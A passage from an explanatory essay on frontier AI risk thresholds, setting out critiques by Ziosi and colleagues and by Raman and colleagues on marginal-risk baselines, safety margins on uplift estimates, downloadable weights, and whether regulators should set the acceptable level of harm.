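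Ziosi and colleagues identify further weaknesses. Many companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds compared with a baseline such as their previous model or a competitor's. Risk can then rise a lot without any single release looking alarming. If each of ten successive models raised a risk by 5% over the one before, the total increase would be about 63%. Raman and colleagues make a similar objection and are especially worried about models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer can't withdraw them later. Companies also tend to judge each risk separately, with no stated method for deciding whether all the risks together are acceptable.

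Another weakness is that company frameworks often leave out a safety margin, according to Ziosi and colleagues. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one to allow for tests that understate a model's abilities, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that fail.

Raman and colleagues explain how a margin could work with uplift, the extra help a model gives someone with a task. Suppose a company's limit is an uplift of 10 percentage points, and a study finds an uplift of 6, with a confidence interval from 1 to 11. The model passes if the company looks only at the average, but fails if the top of the interval also has to be below the limit. They say that if the interval includes the limit, a larger study should follow. For models with downloadable weights, they suggest setting the threshold well below expert ability, perhaps halfway. They also say that some thresholds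 should ignore a model's built-in safeguards, because users can easily get around them.

There is still a serious case for letting companies set their own thresholds. A company knows its model best and can change a threshold quickly when it learns something new. It can also test for a capability before anyone gets hurt. Raman and colleagues accept much of this. They call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, but they admit that probability estimates may be too broad to set a clear limit. For biological and similar weapons, they would allow strict capability thresholds if researchers can find measures that closely track the danger. Capability thresholds are much less suited to discrimination, which depends on where and how an organisation uses a model.

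Company thresholds are therefore a reasonable trigger for extra safeguards but a poor basis for deciding how much risk the public should bear. The company profits from a release, while other people bear much of the harm if it goes wrong. Raman and colleagues propose that governments set the acceptable severity of harm to society and that developers keep their models within that limit, with researchers and civil society helping to assess the wider effects. That goes further than the Safety Report, which describes the lack of outside checks without recommending who should provide them. The two largely agree about what is wrong but differ in purpose.

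People still disagree about whether company thresholds are enough for now or regulators should set the limits. Two kinds of evidence would help settle this. Researchers could check whether models that cross a threshold later contribute to more harm than models that stay below it, although stronger safeguards on the more capable models would make the comparison difficult. They could also test whether several independent evaluators, given the same access to a model, agree on whether it has crossed a threshold. Raman and colleagues treat such agreement as a basic requirement. If evaluators often disagreed, the threshold would be too vague for a company or regulator to rely on.
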